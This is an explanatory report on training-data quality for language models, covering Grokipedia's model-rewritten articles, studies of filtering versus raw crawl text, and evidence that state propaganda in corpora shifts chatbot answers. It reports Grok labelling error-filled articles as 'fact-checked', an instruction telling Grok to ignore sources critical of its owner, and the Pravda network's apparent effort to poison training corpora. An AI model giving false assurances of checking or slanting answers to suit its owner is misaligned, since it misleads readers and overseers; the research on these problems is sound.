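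Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites* reports that over half of Grokipedia's entries largely followed Wikipedia, while a smaller share, often on sensitive subjects, differed a great deal and drew on less reputable sources. The fact-checking site PolitiFact looked at passages that differed from Wikipedia's and found that the new material had no references, had references that did not support it, or was misleading or opinionated. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta cites figures from *What did Elon change?* (2025) showing that, on controversial subjects, 85.3% of Grokipedia's pages cited sources rated "generally unreliable", compared with 53% of Wikipedia's. Wikipedia itself assigns that rating, so someone who thinks its editors are biased will give the comparison less weight.

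Plain factual errors are harder to defend. Adair, who founded PolitiFact, found 32 in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article about him and none in Wikipedia's 700-word one. Grok seemed to have made up only seven of the 32 from nothing. A second Grokipedia article merged him with a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002. Both Grokipedia articles were labeled "fact-checked by Grok". But Adair also credits Grokipedia with finding details and context that Wikipedia lacks, and notes that Wikipedia's article about him contains no criticism of his work.

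### Grokipedia's political slant

Musk presented Grokipedia as a remedy for Wikipedia's liberal bias. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of American politicians to see what Grok had changed. A classifier estimated how likely each sentence's author was to support conservatives or liberals. Wikipedia says that Governor Mike DeWine signed an abortion ban. Grokipedia's sentence begins by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate", which raised the estimated probability that the author supports conservatives from almost 0 to almost 1.

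In February 2026, 89% of Republicans' biographies read as more conservative on Grokipedia, and so did 53% of Democrats'. For 1,022 politicians, Koch and Posztos also had an ideology score based on votes in Congress, negative for liberals and positive for conservatives. In November, the average change from Wikipedia to Grokipedia followed the line

$$\text{shift to the right} = 0.067 + 0.227 \times \text{ideology score}$$

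A conservative with a score of 0.5 moves 0.18 to the right, a liberal with a score of −0.5 moves about 0.05 to the left, and a politician at −0.3 barely moves. Grokipedia therefore tilts right overall and exaggerates the differences between politicians. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. They found no extra shift for Republicans in races where Musk's political committee had spent money. Their classifier can't distinguish taking a side from describing someone's positions, but the pattern also held among the articles closest to Wikipedia's in length.

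In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked four language models to rate the neutrality of 1,394 pairs of articles about politicians from many countries. The models rated Grokipedia's articles as biased 39% of the time and Wikipedia's 29.7% of the time. All four found more bias in Grokipedia, though the gap was smallest for Grok 4. Wikipedia favoured socially liberal politicians, while Grokipedia favoured the economic right. The instructions included a definition of neutrality inspired by Wikipedia's, but when Vlahos and colleagues removed it in a smaller test, 86% of the ratings did not change.

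### The halt in updates

A model-written encyclopedia also depends on its owner to keep the model running. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) examined 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found that decisions had stopped around 24 April. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting, and Grokipedia's SpaceX article still didn't mention the company's well-documented stock market launch in June. An apparent mass rewrite in March had also relabelled many accepted edits as rejected in the log, so readers could no longer rely on it to see what had changed. Updates resumed in late September, and CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported that Grok was again checking pages and handling suggestions.

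Other AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026, compared with about 25 million citations of Wikipedia. Vlahos and colleagues note that future models may train on Grokipedia's text. A developer could then end up with Grok's edits in a corpus without choosing to use Grok as an editor.

### Whether the rewriter knows better

Grok was trained on the text that Musk wants it to correct. He has complained that it was "parroting legacy media", which would make it poorly suited to correcting that media. A model can still improve on its sources, because it has been trained on many accounts of the same thing. If 97 pages correctly give "Paris" as the answer to a question and three give "Copenhagen", the model can correct the three. But if the proportions were reversed, it would change the three correct pages to "Copenhagen", and the next model, trained on the rewritten text,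 would have no trace of the right answer. Rewriting therefore works best on isolated errors and can make widespread ones permanent.

The owner's beliefs enter the rewritten text through the instructions. When Musk announced the plan, he asked users of X for "divisive facts" on which to train Grok, meaning statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". People inclined to answer such a request are not a random sample of well-informed people. The Decoder also reports that in February 2025 an xAI employee told Grok to ignore sources that described Musk or Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. xAI called the change unauthorised and reversed it. The instruction affected Grok's answers rather than its training text, but a similar instruction to a model rewriting the corpus would alter every relevant page. The exaggerated differences in Grokipedia's biographies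 suggest that a rewriter can also add a slant that nobody asked for.

Rewriting also hides where a claim came from. A model learns different patterns from a ministry's press release, a court record and a joke page, partly because their styles differ. If a rewriter restates all three as encyclopedia articles, those differences disappear. And if it deletes a ministry's false casualty figure, the next model can't learn that the ministry published it, which is a fact about the war.

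### Checking against outside evidence

Supporters can reply that a rewriter doesn't have to rely on memory, since it can look up each claim before changing it. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) offers some support. Three models judged the factual accuracy of model-written continuations of 200 passages, and did better when they could compare each continuation with the original, usually human-written text. But the experiment used the original as the standard, so a judge that relied on a false original would count a correction as an error.

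This reply is strong where a good record exists. Columbia Journalism Review reports that on 31 January 2026 Grok suggested an addition to Elon Musk's Grokipedia entry, saying that the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned Musk. The batch of files released the day before mentioned him several times, and a search for his name would have caught the mistake. The error is stronger evidence against the way xAI ran Grokipedia than against what a capable model could do if given the documents.

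Checking a whole corpus would be expensive but possible. If ten trillion tokens contain one checkable claim in every 50, checking all 200 billion claims at one cent each would cost $2 billion. Removing duplicates would reduce the cost. Spending more helps less with claims about a war recorded only by the armies fighting it. A developer could limit the damage from wrong corrections by storing each original with its publisher, its date and the evidence for every change, so that a later team could undo a bad edit. But if those originals also go into the training mix, which the rephrasing experiments support, the model will also learn from the uncorrected errors.

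## The case for training on unfiltered text

The rewriting experiments worked best when developers kept the original text in the training data. Some researchers would go further and keep the whole crawl, including the advertising and the broken pages. An early study, Gao's *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), found that filtering Common Crawl more aggressively could make a GPT-like model worse on a wide range of tasks. Gao suspected that a filter's score only approximates quality, and that selecting too aggressively for high scores makes the text worse.

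The newer concern is that heavy filtering leaves too little text. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) expect this to become a practical limit as developers use more computation for training. DCLM's 3.8 trillion tokens are already fewer than is usually recommended for a model with a trillion parameters. A developer who runs out of filtered text can repeat it, though the benefit shrinks after about four passes, or can return to the 98% that the filters removed. Mohri and colleagues tested whether the discarded text would help.

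### The best model a dataset allows

Most filtering experiments fix the amount of computation and compare what different texts achieve with it. Mohri and colleagues instead asked how good a model a dataset can produce when computation is no object. For a dataset $D$, they defined

$$\mathcal{L}^\star(D) = \min_{M,N}\ \text{loss}(D, M, N)$$

where $M$ is the number of parameters and $N$ the number of training steps. By this measure a dataset isn't penalised for being slow to learn from. A filter helps only if the text it discards would leave even a large, long-trained model worse off.

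Training on all of Common Crawl many times over would take too much compute, so the researchers drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens and trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters. They made five filtered versions of the smallest sample, using the common-word rule, the repetition rule, the English filter, the full set of RefinedWeb rules and the full DCLM pipeline. They then trained models on each version and on the raw sample, in increasingly long runs that repeated the same text many times. They scored each model by its average loss on text from C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a collection of synthetic text.

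The smallest model never did as well when trained on the raw sample as when trained on the four looser filtered versions, even after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the raw sample overtook all five filtered versions with enough training, and larger models needed less training for this to happen. A billion-parameter model trained on the raw sample had the lowest loss, 3.37. Scores on three easy benchmarks were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

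The raw sample also beat the version that had only been through the English filter. The text this filter removed, presumably much of it in other languages, must therefore have helped on balance with predicting English.

The DCLM pipeline left only about 14 million tokens of a 670-million-token sample, which may have been too few for a fair comparison. Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 million DCLM tokens, more than the RefinedWeb version contained. The raw sample still gave better results when the model was large enough and trained for long enough.

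### Random strings and shuffled documents

The researchers then added two kinds of junk on purpose. For the first, they invented 10,000 "words" of three to eight random letters and strung them together into documents. For the second, they took real web pages from outside the sample and shuffled the words within each page.

Random strings and shuffled pages both hurt the smallest model, and the damage shrank as the models grew. With random strings added, larger models did almost as well as on the raw sample alone, and a small amount helped slightly. Adding shuffled pages improved the larger models. At 330 million parameters, every mixture with shuffled pages beat the raw sample after about 11 billion tokens of training, except the one with eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text, which was still improving when the run ended.

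A shuffled page keeps some information, because "France" and "Paris" still appear together. The shuffled pages were also new to the model. After dozens of passes through a small sample, a new shuffled page may help the model more than another pass over a clean one, so the gain might be smaller for a developer who still has fresh text.

The shuffled pages made the model's predictions worse in one place, the first token of a document. At that point the model has no evidence of whether the words will be in order, so its prediction has to cover both cases. After a few words it has that evidence and predicts accordingly. Large models seem to tolerate junk text because they learn to recognise it.

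Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, found that random noise raised the loss by much less than its share of the text. But they also found that performance on later tasks doesn't depend on the loss alone, so noise can do harm that the loss doesn't measure.

### Why size helps

Mohri and colleagues explain the pattern with a much simpler kind of model, one that can hold only a limited number of patterns, $r$. The corpus contains several tasks, each with its own pattern, and the inputs of different tasks never overlap. The lowest error such a model can reach, beyond unavoidable noise, is

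$$\sum_{j=r+1}^{\rho} \sigma_j^2$$

where $\rho$ is the number of patterns in the corpus and $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are their strengths, from strongest to weakest. A pattern is stronger if it is more common.

Suppose a corpus contains news prose with strength 3, advertising with strength 2 and chemistry with strength 1. A model with room for two patterns learns the news and the advertising, and has an error of $1^2 = 1$ from the missing chemistry. Removing the advertisements would make room for the chemistry. A model with room for three patterns learns all of them, so the advertisements don't add to its error.

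This is a sketch devised after the experiments, and a transformer is far more complicated. But it does show that the argument depends on a model being able to tell from the input which kind of text it is reading. Advertising and chemistry are easy to tell apart, but a true and a false sentence about the capital of France can begin with the same words.

### The projection to the whole crawl

The experiments used tiny samples, so Mohri and colleagues measured how much more training raw text needs to overtake filtered text as the sample grows. With a billion-parameter model, the raw text beat the RefinedWeb version after about one pass through 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. A sample 15 times as large therefore took about 150 times as much training. Larger models needed fewer passes, and with an 80-million-parameter model, the raw text never overtook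 the filtered version on the largest sample.

The researchers extended these trends to the 240 trillion tokens of DCLM's full pool in two ways, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assuming four passes through the pool. Both give a crossing point near $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. The largest training run known to the research group Epoch AI is Grok 4's, which used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, a two-thousandth of that. Epoch AI also estimates that the computation behind leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, which would close the gap in a little under five years if it continued. Many current models are much further from the crossing point. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic has said its frontier models mostly used no more than $10^{26}$ operations.

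The two projections agree on the total compute but imply very different models. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so four passes through the pool would mean a model with roughly 170 trillion parameters. At 600 tokens per parameter, the model would have about 17 trillion parameters and make some 40 passes. Both projections also extrapolate a trend from 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times as large, where duplicates are far more common. And they compare the raw crawl only with RefinedWeb's rules, not with the stricter classifier filters. The date when filtering stops helping is much less certain than the direction of the trend.

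### Filtering at present scales

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) supports that direction with a different method. Its researchers ranked web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions and trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100%. The best percentage to keep grew with the amount of computation $C$, approximately as

$$F = 4 \times 10^{-5} \times C^{0.25}$$

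This gives 4% at $10^{20}$ operations and 40% at $10^{24}$. Taken literally, it reaches 100% at about $4 \times 10^{25}$, which is feasible today. But the researchers caution that the curve may bend before then. They also started from Nemotron-CC, whose builders had already cleaned it and added rephrased text. The best filter loosened much more slowly when they trained a fixed-size model for longer instead of enlarging it.

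In the same study, filtering still helped models with 7 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With text that had been through only the RefinedWeb rules, the average score on ten tests was 63.3. Further filtering raised it to 64.8 with DCLM's classifier and 66.5 with the researchers' own. The difference was larger on MMLU, where DCLM's classifier raised the score from 54.6 to 63.1. *FLUX* (2026) reports a similar result for models with 530 million parameters trained on 10.6 billion tokens. Models trained on text selected only by web address and language did worse than those trained on two filtered corpora, although there was about 70% more of the unfiltered text.

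None of these runs was long enough to use up the filtered text, so the extra text in the more loosely filtered corpora could not help. Mohri and colleagues study the opposite case, in which a developer has more computation than good text. They expect filtering to stay important wherever computation is the bottleneck, which is still the case for most developers.

### Junk and stored knowledge

An older experiment seems to contradict all this. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated short biographies of invented people and measured how many of the facts a model could store. They then made the training text one-eighth useful biographies and seven-eighths junk. Most of the junk was biographies of 100 million other invented people, each of whom rarely appeared more than once.

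| Junk text | Times the model saw each useful fact | Knowledge stored, compared with 100 exposures and no junk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million people | 100 | as little as a twentieth |
| 100 million people | 300 | a third |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | about three-quarters |
| 1,000 people, endlessly repeated | 100 | the same |
| 100 million people, with a marker on useful text | 100 | half |
| 100 million people, with a marker on useful text | 300 | the same |

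The results are compatible with Mohri and colleagues' if what matters is whether a model can distinguish junk from useful text. Random strings look nothing like English, whereas the invented junk biographies look just like the useful ones. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token at the start of each useful biography, most of the damage went away. They compare the token to a web address such as wikipedia.org at the top of a page, and found that a model learns on its own which sources are worth learning from. Longer training also reduced the damage, but the run with 1,000 exposures took 80 times as long as the junk-free run and still stored less.

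This suggests keeping poor text but labelling it. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade documents for style, expertise, educational value, efficiency, factual density and factual accuracy, then put a label from "low" to "high" in front of each document. Users of the trained model then ask for the "high" kind of text. In one experiment, they trained models with 7.5 billion parameters from scratch and labelled only the mathematics and code. The average benchmark score was 48.7, compared with 43.1 when training on the same text without labels.

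Labeling text by quality keeps material that a filter would permanently remove, but somebody still has to decide what deserves a high grade. A grader that mistakes a false account for a true one will label it "high", and the model will learn to produce it when asked for high-grade text.

### Toxic text that makes a model easier to correct

Including some toxic text in the training data may also make a model's toxicity easier to reduce later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. 4chan's share of the data ranged from zero to 25%. As expected, the base models became more toxic as that share rose, at least up to 20%. But when they applied several methods for reducing toxicity, most worked much better on the models trained on some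 4chan text.

| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity score, C4 only | Toxicity score, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on sample answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering away from toxicity means finding the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushing the activity the other way while the model writes. If a model has seen little toxic text, that direction may overlap with the directions for unrelated ideas, in which case the push disturbs those ideas too. Li, Chen and colleagues found that simple classifiers could detect toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of the model whose training data included 4chan, which suggests that this model had a more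 distinct concept of toxicity.

Strong steering raised the loss on ordinary text from 2.62 to 3.23 in the model trained on 10% 4chan text, but only from 2.60 to 2.88 in the clean model. Weak steering barely raised the loss. The benefit of steering peaked at about 10% 4chan text and then declined, so the experiment supports including some toxic text, but not whatever amount unfiltered data happens to contain.

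Li, Chen and colleagues tested only toxicity and leave other traits to future research, so their results don't show whether training a model on plenty of propaganda would also make it easier to train the model out of repeating it. The finding may not extend to propaganda, because abuse has a recognisable vocabulary, while an invented casualty figure can look exactly like a real one.

### The exception for false statements

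Mohri and colleagues make an exception for this kind of text. They expect a model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough to learn the wrong capital, however large it is. Their appendix works out when a filter would help. Suppose that a model answers a question in proportion to the answers in similar documents, and that a share $P$ of those documents gives the right one. If a filter is $q$ times as likely to keep a wrong document as a right one, the share of right answers after filtering is

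$$\frac{P}{P + (1-P)\,q}$$

If a filter keeps wrong documents half as often as right ones, it raises the share of right documents from 97% to 98.5%, or from 30% to 46%. If it favours well-written falsehoods and keeps wrong documents twice as often, those shares fall to 94% and 18%. At $q = 1$, the filter keeps both kinds at the same rate and the share doesn't change. Gururangan and colleagues' comparison of reliable and unreliable news suggests that GPT-3's filter was close to this. Filtering therefore helps little where the crawl is already mostly right, and where the crawl is mostly wrong it helps only if the filter can distinguish true documents from false ones.

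Mohri and colleagues tested how often the crawl is right by searching it for documents that shared keywords with MMLU questions and having GPT-5 mini judge whether each document supported or refuted the correct answer. For questions on world religions, they found an average of 5.89 supporting documents and none refuting. For astronomy, college biology and medical genetics, the averages were between 2.0 and 2.8 supporting and between 0.14 and 0.23 refuting. Most of the documents neither supported nor refuted the correct answer.

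The researchers call this a very brief study. They chose subjects with rare keywords, which made the search easier. Exam questions also need an agreed answer, and few governments or companies have a reason to publish false accounts of the planets. The count is weak evidence about text on a war or a disputed election, where one side may publish most of what is available.

### What the loss leaves out

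*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes pretraining loss as a measure of how well a base model compresses text, and as an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength. Mohri and colleagues' result is also more impressive because they tested on C4 and FineWeb-Edu. Both are filtered corpora, which should favour models trained on filtered text, but models trained on the raw crawl did better.

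But a model also lowers its loss on C4 by reproducing the mistakes and slants in that corpus. The three benchmarks test everyday physical reasoning, easy science and social situations, so they would not reveal a political slant either.

Average loss also barely changes when a model learns a rare falsehood. Suppose that one token in 10,000 states a disputed fact, and that bad training text cuts the probability a model gives to the true version from 0.9 to 0.01. The loss on that token rises from about 0.1 to 4.6, but the average loss, which is above 3, rises by only 0.00045. The model could get every disputed fact wrong and still appear unharmed by the bad text.

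An unfiltered crawl avoids the curator's preferences, but it still isn't neutral because it keeps whatever slant the available text has.

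## Does state propaganda in the corpus reach a model's answers?

Some governments make their own text freely available and control what others in the country may print, so a corpus built from the crawl includes their accounts of events. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced official Chinese text from an open corpus to the answers of commercial chatbots, then compared chatbots' answers about 37 other countries. They call such official text state-coordinated media, meaning news that a government scripts or selects, whoever publishes it.

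Waight and colleagues carried out six studies, only one of which directly tests whether training on official text changes a model's answers. They acknowledge that each study alone has other possible explanations, and they base their argument on how well the results fit together.

### Official text in a Chinese corpus

The researchers started with two collections of official text. One had 530,694 articles, printed in party and commercial newspapers from 2012 to 2022, that earlier work had traced to central government scripts. The other had 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political doctrine of China's leader, Xi Jinping, and shows users approved news. They then searched for the same wording in the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus drawn from Common Crawl.

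To compare two documents, they listed every run of five consecutive words in each. If no run repeats within a document, the similarity score is

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n_1 n_2}}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of runs in the two documents and $s$ is the number they share. The researchers counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. A news article with 100 runs and a web page with 400 would have to share 40. Two assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of them involved copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other put the figure at 95%.

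About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents (1.64%) matched. The rate was about the same for documents about football or the weather, but for those that mentioned political leaders, institutions or other official subjects, it ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword.

Waight and colleagues point out that 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's website. The comparison is uneven because it counts official wording found on any website but only those Wikipedia pages that come from Wikipedia's own site. When they searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, they found it in 0.13% of documents, which reduces the ratio to about 12.

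Only 12.2% of the matching documents came from a known government or Chinese news site, so a curator who blocked all of those sites would still miss most of the matches. The ten sites with the most matches included a fiction site and a machinery manufacturer's site. Most matching documents shared only some passages with an official article. The researchers suggest that crawlers collect some scripted articles directly from newspapers, but that official phrases more often spread across the Chinese internet as people reuse them. The matches also don't measure the effect of censorship, which keeps critical text from appearing.

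### Phrases that commercial models have memorised

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their corpora, so the researchers looked for traces of official text in the models themselves. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of the official articles and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and asked it to continue. A phrase counted as memorised if the number of edits needed to turn the model's ending into the real one was less than 40% of the length of the longer ending.

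The five GPT and Claude models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the official phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary ones. A model could also complete a phrase without having memorised it if the phrase had only one natural ending, so the researchers looked up the endings that followed each opening in a sample of CulturaX. They found only one ending for 44% of the ordinary phrases but for 6.5% of the official ones, so the official phrases should have been harder to guess.

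Many of the official phrases are strings of party slogans that appear in a huge number of documents. A model that completes them has almost certainly trained on official language, but not necessarily on any particular article. The researchers therefore also tested three-sentence passages chosen at random from widely reprinted scripts, and the models reproduced some of those too.

### Adding official news to Llama's training

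To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues further pretrained copies of Meta's Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese and probably almost no official Chinese news. One copy trained on scripted news. Another trained on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length. A third trained on ordinary Chinese web pages of similar length, with official wording removed. The researchers then gave every copy the same short post-training, mostly in English, so that it could answer questions.

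GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China, asked in Chinese, with those of a Llama model that had received only the post-training. If the extra text had made no difference, each copy's answer would have been more favourable to the Chinese government about half the time. After 6,400 training examples of scripted news, the copy's answer was more favourable almost 80% of the time. Unscripted news and ordinary web pages also raised the rate, but by less. So some of the change came from training on any Chinese text, and the scripted articles added to it.

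When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 examples of scripted news, it answered no and described China as a democratic country. The copy trained on ordinary web pages still described China as autocratic. Results on other questions were less consistent. When asked whether local elections in China are fair, the copy trained on ordinary web pages answered only that they are, while the copy trained on unscripted state news added that candidates need government approval.

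This is the study's best causal evidence, because the copies differed only in their additional training text. But the 80% figure measures how often an answer became more favourable, not by how much. Waight and colleagues also warn that Llama was trained on the official news last, and that models tend to retain recent text better. In a commercial model's training data, the same articles would be scattered among trillions of other tokens. When the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese, the official text had less effect, so extensive post-training in Chinese might reduce it. They got similar results with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

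The scripted news also affected answers in other languages. The effect was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many written characters with the simplified Chinese of the training articles. English answers shifted less. If commercial models behave the same way, they should describe China more favourably when users ask in Chinese.

### The same question in Chinese and English

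The researchers put the same political questions to commercial models in both languages, then translated the answers so that judges couldn't tell which language each had come from. Nine research assistants fluent in Chinese compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5. They chose the answer originally written in Chinese as more favourable 75.3% of the time on questions about China, and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, on questions about other countries.

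With language models as judges, the researchers could test more systems.

| Model | Questions on which the Chinese answer was more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

In both families, the larger model showed the bigger gap. A correction based on human judgements barely changed the results.

The pattern also held for questions from real users. The researchers took 822 prompts that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 more from Chinese question-and-answer sites. They estimate that only 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat concerned Chinese politics. In nearly half of a small sample of those political conversations, the user asked ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay or a work document. A favourable tone could therefore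 reach readers who don't know that a chatbot wrote the text.

The two versions of each question differ only in language, so the language must cause the difference in tone, but state media may not be the reason. People who write in Chinese may view China more favourably without any direction from the government, and companies may do less post-training in Chinese than in English. The Llama experiment supports the state media explanation, since scripted news had more effect than other Chinese text. The commercial models also gave more favourable answers in Chinese about Russia and North Korea in many cases, but not consistently about Britain or the United States, which is evidence against the idea that models are simply more polite in Chinese.

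### Press freedom in 37 countries

If media control has this effect in China, it should have the same effect elsewhere. Waight and colleagues selected 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their main language, so that one government has most of the influence over news in that language. This excludes languages such as English, Spanish and Arabic. They asked four GPT and Claude models about 134 questions per country on its leaders, institutions and political system, in both the local language and English.

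The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour those in power. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the local language were about as favourable as those in English, or somewhat less so. The pattern held for most models when the researchers replaced English with Spanish or Chinese, and it also held when they used other measures of media freedom.

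This result is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ in other ways, such as wealth and the amount of text online. As a check, the researchers asked about the United States and China in each of the 37 languages. Answers about the United States did not show the same pattern, so a general tendency to be positive in some languages can't explain the result. But the models were also somewhat more favourable to China in languages from countries with less press freedom.

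### Replication on newer models

The paper spent almost a year and a half in peer review, according to the researchers' article in Good Authority, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. By the time the paper came out in May 2026, companies had retired most of the models it covered, so the team repeated the tests on models including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

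Messing, one of the researchers, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers in the local language, across the 37 countries and China. Squaring that figure gives 0.79, so differences in press freedom could statistically account for about four-fifths of the variation between countries. Every newer model gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, so two years of work on better and safer models had not removed the pattern.

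The new tests differ from the old ones, which makes exact comparisons difficult. *Cross-National Audit*, the page describing the new test of 37 countries, reports that the team excluded questions a model refused to answer, whereas the original study included them. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%. If DeepSeek refused mainly the most sensitive questions, its remaining answers may misrepresent its slant.

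The newer models also completed more official phrases from memory, but part of that increase may come from a change in the testing method. *Memorization Evidence* reports that the newer models were told to continue the text without comment and could write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the older models. The researchers looked for the best match anywhere in the response, so longer responses had more chances to match.

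Comparing a model's answers in two languages also cannot show that it favours a government if it does so equally in both. *Cross-Model Audit* instead compared nine models with each other within each language. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both English and Chinese, and some of its English answers contained official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy".

### State media from 136 countries

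In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (October 2026), Li, Haider and colleagues released a dataset that allows similar research on many more governments. They collected every page in FineWeb and its multilingual successor, FineWeb-2, that came from the website of a state media outlet listed in the State Media Monitor database. This gave them 118 million articles in 114 languages. State Media Monitor also rates how much editorial control a government has over each outlet, which separates independent public broadcasters such as the BBC from outlets such as Russia's RT.

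In the English web crawls, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. State media of all kinds fell from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19%, so controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14% of all English pages to 0.18%, while other state media fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%.

| Type of outlet | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent | 0.22% | 0.01% |

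The share from controlled outlets rose only slightly, while independent broadcasters almost disappeared. Li, Haider and colleagues found that the sharpest change came in late 2024, and they attribute it to publishers opting out of crawling, as many reputable news sites have done.

The label "controlled" also applies to some media from governments that aren't authoritarian. In 2025 State Media Monitor reclassified the US agency that runs Voice of America as controlled, and the researchers applied the 2025 labels to every year. As a result, the United States has about 9.2 million English pages with that label, more than Russia's 8.3 million. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share would have risen from 33% to 82%.

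State media makes up a much larger share of the text in some smaller languages. It supplies 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 8.3% of the Turkmen pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages. It also supplies 7.7% of the pages in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, but those all come from outlets independent of government control.

For Chinese, the share is 0.2%, compared with the 1.64% of CulturaX documents that matched official wording. The two corpora differ, but much of the gap is probably because Li, Haider and colleagues counted pages on state media sites, while Waight and colleagues searched for official wording on any site. The new dataset therefore probably understates how much official text reaches a corpus, at least where other sites often copy it.

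### Government rules and shared corpora

A government can also regulate training data directly. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies offering such services to the public to use lawful data sources and uphold "core socialist values". Under a Chinese technical standard, developers are to check each source before collecting text from it, and reject it if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. That category includes text that the authorities consider a threat to state power or to the country's honour, so a rule like this removes criticism from a corpus to which scripted news may already have added praise.

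The measures also call for public platforms that share training data. In December 2023 the Cyber Security Association of China, which works under the country's internet regulator, released a Chinese corpus for developers. Official text can also reach developers without government action. Waight and colleagues got their Xuexi Qiangguo articles from a Chinese corpus that an online community compiled and anyone can download.

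These rules apply to services offered in China, so they may help explain why Chinese models are more favourable to China's government than American ones. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's answers were more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of questions. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the corpus from that of post-training, where Chinese companies also have to take the rules into account.

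Waight and colleagues report no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence language models, though they expect such attempts in future. Others believe one such campaign has already begun. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, has published millions of pieces of Russian propaganda. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a group that researches disinformation, concludes that the network is almost certainly meant to shape the answers of some language models. DFRLab found the network's pages in Common Crawl and saw signs that models had trained on them.

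### Chatbots tested on Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims

Propaganda in a crawl does not necessarily reach a chatbot's answers, and the largest test so far suggests that it rarely does. For *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) asked five leading models 6,000 questions about Ukraine and collected nearly 90,000 answers. They generated some questions from Kremlin propaganda and others from ordinary news reports. Fewer than 10% of answers to questions about narratives the Kremlin was promoting agreed with those narratives, and the rate was even lower for ordinary questions. Answers that presented the Kremlin's view of an event also challenged it more than half the time.

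In their preprint, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, Greene and Shapiro argue that earlier tests exaggerated the problem of state propaganda in models' answers. They criticise those tests for using too few questions and for lacking an explanation of how the questions were chosen. They also found that no model was best on every measure. Google's Gemini did not cite Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin views, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with Kremlin positions.

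A smaller test in August 2026 also gave mostly reassuring results. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, wrote questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots debunked most of the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

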